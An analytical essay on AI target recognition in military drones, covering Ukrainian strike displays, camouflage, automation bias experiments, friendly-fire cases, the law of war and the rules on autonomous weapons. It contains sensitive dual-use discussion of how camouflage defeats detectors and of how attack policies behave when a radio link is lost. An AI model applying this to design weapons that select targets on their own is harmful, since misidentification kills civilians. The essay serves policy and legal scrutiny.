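A separate Pentagon project would put AiTR on gun turrets, and later on soldiers' rifles, mainly to shoot down small drones. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) reports that the software must detect drones at more than 600 metres, tell them from birds and keep a human in the loop. The article lists requirements for ranges and speeds, but not for what the operator sees when the software cannot tell a drone from a bird.

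### Coloured boxes and the Hornet

Ukrainian strike videos are the best public view of such a display in combat. In December 2025 the German newspaper Bild analysed footage from the 1st Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard, filmed near Pokrovsk. In the footage, software draws green boxes around potential targets and purple boxes around some of them. A box turns red when the operator approves an attack with the cursor.

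Summaries of Bild's report disagree about what the purple boxes mark. The Ukrainian news site Censor.net says they mark priority targets, while benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* says they mark targets the system has "pre-recognized". If purple means recognised, the display separates detecting an object from identifying it, and a covered tank could stay green until a person identified it. If purple means priority, the colour shows how valuable the target is, and a doubtful air-defence launcher could be purple while an obvious truck was green. Both summaries say the operator can choose which objects matter most, which slightly favours the second reading.

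Neither mentions a confidence score, a list of possible labels or a way to mark an object as doubtful. These may exist, since a unit has good reason not to publish every detail of its software. The videos are also a selected sample of strikes, so viewers do not see the boxes that operators rejected or the vehicles that had no box.

Sergey Sumlenny, who directs a research centre in Berlin, told Bild that fully automatic strikes were not in use because the front was too chaotic and the software might hit friendly equipment. A Ukrainian source confirmed that the footage was genuine but preferred the term "advanced computer vision" to AI.

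The Hornet drone, which Azov also flies, reportedly works in a similar order. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* summarises an April 2026 Bild report that the software highlights objects automatically and an operator, connected by Starlink, approves selected ones before the drone attacks. RFE/RL calls this a "choose-and-forget" sequence and says that the operator picks an object that AI "may" have flagged. It is therefore unclear whether an operator can also select a vehicle that the software missed. If so, a vehicle hidden from the detector could still be attacked, provided that the operator is watching the whole picture and not just the objects the software highlights. RFE/RL adds that one person could oversee several Hornets at once, which would leave less time to watch each picture.

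Ukraine's defence ministry has described these drones in ways that are hard to reconcile. *Smart weapons* says a human operator makes the final decision on the target. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying the software identifies a launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and steers the drone into its dive. Both statements could be true if a person approves the designation, or chooses the area and the kind of target before the drone arrives. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) says the identification happens in the final phase of flight, when an operator would have little time to consider a doubtful case.

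The ministry also says that the software separates decoys from real equipment by comparing shape, surface and engine heat. These measurements will sometimes conflict. An object shaped like a launcher but with no engine heat could be a decoy or a real launcher that has been parked all night. Seeing that conflict could help an operator, but the ministry does not say whether the display shows it or the software resolves it automatically.

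### Highlighting possible hiding places

On reconnaissance drones, the software can flag objects with less certainty because its output leads to another look, not directly to an attack. A project manager at TAF Industries, a Ukrainian drone maker, told RBC-Ukraine that the software highlights objects whose silhouettes resemble vehicles or concealed positions, as a backup for operators who tire during long flights. Highlighting a resemblance lets the software mark objects that it cannot identify.

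The crews do much of the searching themselves. They fly over the same area for months and compare what they see with the previous mission, looking for new vehicle tracks, fresh trenches and other changes. Analysts at the command post watch the same video, replay it if the operator may have missed something and compare it with other intelligence, so they can follow up on an object that the operator leaves undecided. The manager added that nets and terrain easily hide vehicles by day, while at night a running engine stands out against the cold ground. A crew could mark a suspicious clump of bushes in the afternoon and check it with a thermal camera after dark.

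He gives no error rates, and he has a product to sell. He also does not say whether the system highlights an obvious truck the same way as a faint shape under a net. If it does, the operator cannot tell from the screen which highlights need a second look.

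## Does the operator correct the machine's errors?

An operator can correct the software only by seeing or knowing something that it did not use. When a tank is covered, an operator who knows the area may notice what has changed, but one who has just started a shift and sees only an enlarged crop of the same blurred pixels can do little more than guess.

### What a person can add

Much of the evidence for a hidden vehicle, such as the track marks and the weak bridge in Kuzyakin's examples, lies outside the box a detector draws. A detector that checks single frames for a vehicle's appearance doesn't use either of these clues.

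People can also see through a disguise they haven't met before, such as hay on a howitzer. This claim rests more on common sense than on experiments, and people can still be fooled, as operators were when they fired at inflatable tanks.

Some people become very good at spotting camouflage. Jagwire's *‘Camouflage breakers’ can find a target in less than a second* reports on experiments at Augusta University in which experts saw a scene for one-twentieth of a second. They could tell that the scene hid something and identify the object about as fast and as well as people identify objects that stand out. An ordinary drone crew watching poor video may do far worse.

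One argument against relying on the operator is that the operator and the network see the same video, so branches that hide the turret from the network hide it from the operator too. The operator may also have only seconds to decide, and has already seen the software's box and perhaps a name for the vehicle. If the operator and the software fail on the same images, the operator will correct few of the software's errors.

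### Accepting and rejecting cues

The loose threshold in the earlier example produced 114 cues, of which 16 were tanks and 98 were false alarms. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how the outcome depends on the operator.

| Who decides | Tanks accepted | False alarms accepted | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the system accepts every cue | 16 | 98 | 14% |
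| Careful operator: accepts 90% of tanks, 5% of false alarms | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Credulous operator: accepts 90% of tanks, 30% of false alarms | 14.4 | 29.4 | 33% |
| Sceptical operator: accepts 50% of tanks, 2% of false alarms | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The careful operator removes about 93 false alarms and loses one or two tanks. The credulous operator finds just as many tanks, but two out of three acceptances are wrong. The sceptical operator is seldom wrong but accepts only eight tanks. That is two more than the strict threshold would have shown, so most of the benefit of lowering the threshold is lost. Four more tanks have no cue, so none of these operators can find them without searching the rest of the picture.

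Public figures on how accurately drone crews tell correct machine detections of camouflaged vehicles from false ones are hard to find. Experiments on related tasks give some idea of what affects their accuracy.

### How a cue changes the search

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports the experiment closest to this problem. Sixteen people, eight of them Army personnel, sat in a room whose walls displayed hilly terrain and looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines while also watching a gauge on a simulated helmet display. The tanks and soldiers had camouflage colours. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to soldiers, and became a marker when the target came into view.

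Participants found mines cued by arrows much faster than uncued ones, with no significant difference in accuracy. They also found nearly all the tanks and soldiers.

One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue. The researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and had given it more contrast than the other targets. Participants found the device 72 percent of the time when it appeared near an uncued soldier, but only 53 percent when it appeared near a cued tank.

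Yeh and colleagues concluded that the cue drew attention to one object and away from others. The design also allows a simpler explanation. Participants reported only one object per trial, and the arrow led them to the tank quickly, so they had less time to come across the device. A drone crew that deals with the marked object and moves on would miss other objects for either reason.

An imperfect aid may narrow attention less. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel look for camouflaged targets with cues of varying reliability. Yeh's (2000) doctoral thesis on the same question, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports that people noticed unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they kept searching on their own.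 Cues can still draw too much attention in newer headsets. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested 56 people searching a room of 48 objects and found that imperfect cues supported fast, accurate search but were sometimes too compelling.

False cues can do more harm than missing ones. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in simulated grassland scenes. One group used aids that left some tanks unmarked, while the other group's aids marked every tank but also put tank symbols over some houses. The aids' reliability ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

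People whose aid left some tanks unmarked searched for longer and never did worse than they had without an aid. People whose aid put false symbols on houses missed more tanks than they had without an aid, even when only a few symbols were false and although every tank was marked. They were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the other group. As false symbols increased, they spent less time on each scene, and Monfort and colleagues suspect that they gave up. The false symbols did more harm when tanks were distant. Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so people seem not to have noticed how much the false symbols were hurting their performance.

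Part of this effect may come from the experiment's design. Tanks and falsely marked houses together totalled 36 in each set of scenes, so tanks became rarer as false symbols became more common. The least reliable aid in the second group marked 9 tanks and 27 houses. People tend to miss rare targets even without false cues.

The findings are still a reason not to set a very low threshold. Only one in seven of the 114 cues marks a tank, a smaller share than with the worst aid in the experiment. But the tanks in Monfort and colleagues' experiment stood in the open, where people needed little help. An operator searching for vehicles under nets would miss many more without an aid, so the cues would help more.

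Unlabelled boxes may be less harmful. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, researchers drew yellow boxes around all 24 items in a display, whether or not they were targets. With the boxes, people made fewer errors on the faintest targets, which differed from their surroundings by 15 grey levels out of 255. The netted vehicle in the earlier example differed from the grass by 10. The boxes only showed people where to look, whereas a tank symbol over a house misidentifies the house. This may explain the different results, and although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it, the possibility justifies testing unlabelled boxes with soldiers.

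The results also seem to conflict on targets that the aid did not mark, which people often missed in Yeh and colleagues' test but usually found in Monfort and colleagues'. In Monfort and colleagues' test, the unmarked targets were ordinary tanks, participants knew that the aid missed some, and they had no time limit. The nuclear device in Yeh and colleagues' test was rare and unlike the other targets. A vehicle under an unusual cover has more in common with that device than with an ordinary tank.

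### Rare targets

People miss rare things even when no software is involved. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this in a laboratory version of baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among overlapping photographs. Some of these misses are slips, in which people answer "no" too quickly and would correct themselves if they could. But the general effect has held up, and researchers are still working on its causes. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation: when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. They therefore find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

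In the largest study, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, so rarity alone may not explain the whole gap. A drone crew would have the same difficulty with an unusual cover.

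A detector makes tanks more common among the objects it cues and rarer among the rest. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 objects are tanks, or 2 percent. Among the cues the share is 14 percent, which should keep the operator alert. But only four of the 886 objects without a cue are tanks, or less than 0.5 percent. An operator asked to check the rest of the picture for tanks the detector missed is therefore searching for very rare targets, which is the kind of search people do worst.

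### When the software suggests an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries by asking them to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own answer.

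People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often in the harder ones. If the advice contradicted their first answer about half the time, they yielded to it in nearly half of the disagreements. Telling them that the AI had been extensively tested, rather than that it was still in training, raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

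Deferring to the AI was sometimes reasonable, because many participants were close to guessing. In practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5 right, when chance would give 2.5. With AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. An operator looking at a shape under a net may also be close to guessing.

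People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same task given to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

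The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice answers right against the civilians' 52 percent. The gap between the groups remained after the model allowed for this difference in skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but in their model neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in many other ways and took the test three years later.

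The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. That figure is doubtful. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets had no reason to switch in those rounds, but the paper seems to count them as rejecting the advice because they didn't.

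Neither aircraft experiment tested what people do when the software detects nothing, because both always gave participants an object to judge. Similar experiments with working drone crews are hard to find.

### The Patriot shootings

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system had identified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars, and the crew fired in self-defence on its recommendation. A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion, killing the pilot.

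The National Interest's *Fact* says that the British ultimately blamed the loss of the Tornado on a fault in the equipment that should have identified it as friendly, while an unofficial account blamed the Patriot's classification. Both could have contributed. In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the shootings to both human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn add that the Army's established practice favoured the automated settings.

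Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on the choices procurement officials and contractors made about software development long before the war, which he argues were central to the accidents. If he is right, better judgement by the crew would have addressed only part of the problem.

The Patriot crew worked from radar data, had no picture of the aircraft, and thought that a missile was about to hit them. A drone operator looking at a covered tank has a picture, can often fly the drone closer, and is usually far from the tank, so there is less excuse for a weak check. The Patriot's software raised a false alarm that somebody could have questioned, but when a detector misses a covered tank, the operator has no alert to question.

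Such mistakes continued after 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentions that a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after taking it for a Houthi missile.

People can also overrule software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding lists the same incident as a case of poor software development, so the shootdown is not clear evidence that the crew alone was at fault.

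### Remedies

One remedy is to have operators answer before they see the software's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically and check the software's answer independently. In both aircraft experiments, people answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much answering first helped. For a covered vehicle, the display can withhold the name "T-90" for a few seconds, but hiding the box around the vehicle would remove the benefit of the cue.

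A second person could catch more errors. Suppose two credulous operators each accept 90 percent of tanks and 30 percent of false alarms, and the system keeps only the cues that both accept. If their errors are independent, 13 tanks and 9 false alarms remain, so about 60 percent of the accepted cues are tanks, compared with 33 percent for one operator.

Two operators who look at the same picture will probably not make independent errors. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one kind of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with 6.8 percent expected by chance. A target that is hard for one person may be hard for everybody. The second operator should therefore see a different frame or sensor image and not know what the first one decided. Many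 European breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, but published trials of this practice with drone crews are hard to find.

Evidence is mixed on whether training operators on the software's known failures helps them correct its errors. Yeh's thesis suggests that people who have experienced imperfect cues keep looking at the rest of the scene. Monfort and colleagues let participants practise with a perfect aid and a very poor one and told them that the aids would vary, but false symbols still made them miss tanks. General teaching about AI could even increase reliance on the software if it stops at the level of knowledge where Horowitz and Kahn found the most reliance.

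Telling operators to try harder is unlikely to cure the rare-target effect, because people have surprisingly little voluntary control over it, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Airport security services insert artificial images of weapons into scanner images, so that staff see targets more often and learn at once when they have missed one. An army could do the same in training with recordings of covered vehicles that its detector had missed, and also measure how many each operator finds. Inserting them into live video would be dangerous, because a crew might fire at the place where the false tank appeared.

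Limiting the pace of work has the least direct evidence behind it. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's study combined less time with more hidden features, so the effect of the time limit can't be isolated. Monfort and colleagues set no time limit, and people still hurried when there were many false symbols. Removing a deadline may therefore help less than reducing the number of cues.

Suppose the operator has 19 minutes for the 114 cues, half the time needed to check them all at 20 seconds each. An operator who carefully checked only the 57 highest-scoring cues would accept about 9 tanks and 2 false alarms. If rushing through all 114 raised the share of false alarms accepted to 30 percent, the operator would accept about 14 tanks and 29 false alarms.

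## What must happen when identification stays in doubt?

A drone finds a large shape under netting and straw at the edge of a wheat field. It may be a tank or a combine harvester, which is about as wide and, on some models, also runs on tracks. The software's top label is "tank", with a confidence score of 0.55. The operator has flown lower and tried the thermal camera but still cannot tell. The law of war and the army's own policies determine whether it may attack, and no treaty sets a confidence score above which an attack becomes lawful.

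### Distinction, verification and doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An enemy tank almost always qualifies, but a combine harvester qualifies only if soldiers are using it for something like hiding ammunition.

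Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An operator with plenty of battery and no enemy nearby could feasibly keep watching the shape until somebody moved it, or send for a second drone. A unit that expects the shape to open fire has fewer options. Better equipment raises the standard, because a check that was impossible with one camera becomes feasible with two. The same article requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

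If an object is normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, and it is unclear whether the enemy is using it for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that the enemy is not. This presumption applies if the operator knows that the shape in the field is a harvester and doubts only whether soldiers are using it. If the operator is unsure whether it is a harvester or a tank, the article may not apply, because tanks are not normally in civilian use. A broader reading would still protect the shape, since an attack could destroy the kind of object the article is meant to protect.

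The choice between these readings may matter little in practice. Even without the presumption, an attacker needs a real basis for concluding that the shape is a tank. A cover of straw or tarpaulin is not enough, because farmers also cover their machinery this way. Article 37 expressly permits camouflage and decoys, so a crew may hide a tank under straw, although doing so makes every straw-covered machine in the district look more suspicious.

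States differ on how far doubt should restrain an attacker. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the similar presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States objected to the presumption for objects in a 1992 Pentagon report to Congress on the Gulf War, which argued that Article 52(3) was not part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The report complained that the article shifted the burden of establishing an object's use from the defender, who knows the facts, to the attacker, who does not. This argument has some force for covered objects, because the people who spread the straw know what is under it, but a farmer who has covered a harvester has no way to tell the attacker what it is.

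The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision replaced that passage with a requirement that commanders presume a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. In one respect, this rule suits the shape in the field better than Article 52(3), because it is not limited to objects normally in civilian use. The revision does not specify how strong the information must be, and a score of 0.55 from a network that its developers never tested on straw is very weak information.

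### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, a definition CSIS also uses. The directive does not ban such weapons. Its January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before launch by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so the directive does not require a person to look at a possible target before the weapon attacks it.

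The testing rules bear more directly on covers. Developers must show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy who takes feasible countermeasures. Netting and straw are among the cheapest countermeasures, so a test that used only bare tanks would hardly meet this requirement. If the system cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

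The original 2012 version contained an explicit rule for lost radio links. It covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle and lost contact, it was not allowed to choose a different target by itself. The Pentagon could still approve another weapon designed to choose its own targets.

The directive is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress, so anyone relying on these provisions should check that the 2023 version is still in force.

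### The September 2026 text

Governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026. The chair of the expert group said it was adopted on Friday 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, but Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* gives Saturday 5 September, probably because the talks ran overnight.

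The conference did not publish the text at once, so early accounts of it came from participants and campaigners. In Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), a Swiss agency report, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, says that the text reaffirms the need for substantial human control and calls this the crucial point. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* similarly summarises the group as concluding that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control.

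Neither summary settles whether a person must judge each target. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that a draft the group discussed in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". Turkey said at a United Nations meeting that it reads these references as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander could set limits in advance and leave the software to determine whether a shape in the field is a target.

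Van Rooijen told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". Her organisation complained about the definition of an autonomous weapon and the measures to reduce harm to civilians. Reuters adds that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement, but does not say how much it obtained. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. If a weapon must do all three, the definition excludes a drone that only follows an object chosen by its operator.

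At the CCW's review conference in November, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. For now, an army that cannot identify a shape in the field has only existing law and its own rules to guide it.

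### When the radio link fails

Jamming or a hill can cut the connection between the drone and its operator while the operator is still undecided. The drone then has to follow a policy chosen beforehand.

| Policy | Who judges the shape | Main cost | Effect of a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the attack | Nobody, so the shape survives | The enemy can protect tanks by jamming | Little |
| Continue only against an object that a person chose | The operator, before the link failed | The judgement may be out of date | The drone may lose the object or follow the wrong one |
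| Let software choose within set limits | The software, inside limits that a commander set | Nobody can correct a wrong label | The label and its score may both be wrong |

Abandoning the attack is the safest policy for the harvester's owner but the most damaging for the army. CSIS estimates that it often takes only one or two drones to destroy a target, instead of eight or nine, when they can finish their approach without a stable link. An army that gives up this ability loses drones and leaves tanks in action. If the battery allows, the drone can circle until the link returns, so that a human may still decide whether to attack.

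A drone that continues its attack on an object a person has chosen relies on target lock, which does not require the software to know what the object is. For the shape in the field, this policy should give the same result as abandoning the attack, because the operator never decided that the shape was a tank. The controls therefore have to separate locking onto an object from permission to attack it. An operator may lock onto a doubtful object only to keep it in view, and if the drone treats every lock as permission, it will attack that object when the link is lost.

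A sound decision to attack can become outdated before the drone reaches its target. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 1 kilometre in 50 seconds but needs more than four minutes for 5 kilometres, long enough for a farmer to walk out to the field. The duty to cancel the attack still applies, but nobody can do so once contact with the drone is lost. A short time limit on continuing without contact reduces this risk. Camouflage adds another risk, because a tracker that loses a low-contrast shape may then lock onto a haystack or a second covered vehicle beside it. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect such drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may be acceptable around an isolated tank but not beside a farmhouse.

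### The ALMA demonstration

In a Swedish test in January 2026, software chose a drone's target. The Swedish arms maker BAE Systems Bofors is developing the drone, ALMA, as a cheap weapon that searches an area until it finds something to attack. Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up* describes it as a concept that the company is working on with startups, including Scaleout Systems, which supplied the software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware adds that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

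*Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, published by the maker, Scaleout, describes software that distinguishes several types of target, selects among them on board and needs no continuous radio link. TechRadar claims that no human was involved at all, but it also reports that a person started the system, people set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by with a continuous connection. Both accounts can be true, since a drone may have a link without needing it. But in that case the test did not show what happens when the link is gone and nobody can step in. TechRadar notes that BAE's own release about the event does not mention the strike.

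Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a company post from February, makes the stronger claim that a test in Arctic conditions had "no operator in the loop". The post never names ALMA and lists different target vehicles, and Tom's Hardware treats the test as a separate demonstration. Scaleout reports accurate positions and stable pursuit but gives no rate of wrong labels. It acknowledges that camouflage and new types of target degrade the model's performance, and proposes frequent retraining, which helps later drones but not one already in flight that meets a new cover for the first time.

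Neither press account mentions nets on the target or farm machinery on the range, so the published results are of little help with the shape in the field. The ranking step does not settle what an object is either, because it assumes that all the objects are targets and determines only which matters most. If a harvester is the only large object in the area and the software labels it a tank, it comes top of the list.

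### Brave1's assurance

Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets entirely on its own. In response, a spokesperson for the Ukrainian defence organisation Brave1 told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI "may help at certain parts of the process".

CSIS also concludes that people still make the decisions to attack. In a December 2024 assault near Lyptsi, which CSIS calls the first fully unmanned operation, people still remotely controlled the dozens of ground vehicles and drones involved.

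However, "authorized" could mean that an operator approved one particular object seconds before impact, approved it minutes earlier, or approved a mission to attack any tank in a given area. Starting the system, as a person did in the Swedish test, is also a form of authorisation. Brave1's spokesperson probably meant the approval of a particular object, given how the Hornet reportedly works, but he did not specify this in his quoted remarks. Ukraine also had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS published its study, so his statement describes a practice that could change. CSIS expects that human control may shift towards higher-level supervision.

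### Why a person should judge doubtful objects

The law of war places duties on states and people, not on software. A commander can explain why he believed a shape was a tank, and a court can judge whether that belief was reasonable, but software cannot answer for a mistake. ThePrint reports that some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. Others would reply that the commander who launched the weapon remains responsible. That is fair if he could foresee how the weapon would behave, but this is hard when it has not been tested against the target's camouflage. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

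An operator also needs local knowledge to judge a doubtful object, especially when camouflage hides most of its shape. He may know that the harvest has begun, that tractors made the ruts in the field, or that the family in the nearby house has not left. He can also ask a ground unit or leave the case open until the next day.

Operators sometimes follow wrong suggestions, so requiring one to approve a tightly cropped image labelled "tank" adds little protection. For human judgement to be useful, the operator needs time, a wider view and the right to leave the object unidentified. Losing the link to the operator removes all three, which is a reason to break off the attack if the object is still in doubt.

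### Why bounded autonomy can be lawful

Additional Protocol I does not require a person to watch the target at the moment of impact. Artillery crews have long fired at places they cannot see, relying on earlier checks. A commander can likewise confirm before launch that civilians have left an area, then restrict the weapon to that area, to an hour or two, and to a few types of vehicle.

Such limits can matter more than the quality of the recogniser. In an invented example, the software attacks anything it labels "tank". It gives that label to 80 percent of bare tanks and 5 percent of bare farm machines. When both are covered, it gives the label to 50 percent of the tanks and 30 percent of the farm machines.

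| Search area | Tanks attacked | Farm machines attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuated strip with 20 tanks and 2 farm machines, all bare | 16 | 0.1 | under 1% |
| The same strip, all covered | 10 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Farming district with 2 tanks and 200 farm machines, all bare | 1.6 | 10 | 86% |
| The same district, all covered | 1 | 60 | 98% |

The same software tells vehicles apart fairly well in the evacuated strip but is disastrous in the farming district. Covers make it worse in both places, but far more so where civilians have machinery. The commander also needs current knowledge of the area, because ten farmers returning for the harvest would change the first two rows considerably.

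Software can be more careful than a person in some situations. A soldier who thinks an unidentified vehicle is about to shell his unit has a strong reason to shoot first. A drone has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait, move closer or give up. They can also let the software cancel an attack without letting it choose one. If the operator approved an attack on a tank before the link failed, and the object no longer looks like a tank on the final approach, the drone breaks off. Camouflage covers would then cause it to abandon attacks on many real tanks. The army would lose a drone and miss a target each time, but this error would not kill a civilian.

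In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are inherently military, such as tanks. The software would then not have to decide whether soldiers were using a harvester to store ammunition, which it could seldom judge from a picture. It would still have to tell a tank from a harvester, which the straw camouflage is meant to prevent.

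The Israeli Harpy, an older weapon, faces less of this difficulty. According to TechRadar, it has been in service since the 1990s and finds and attacks radar transmitters without being given their locations. A working air-defence radar can be detected by its signal, and farm machines emit nothing similar, but a tank parked under straw with its engine off has no comparable signal to detect.
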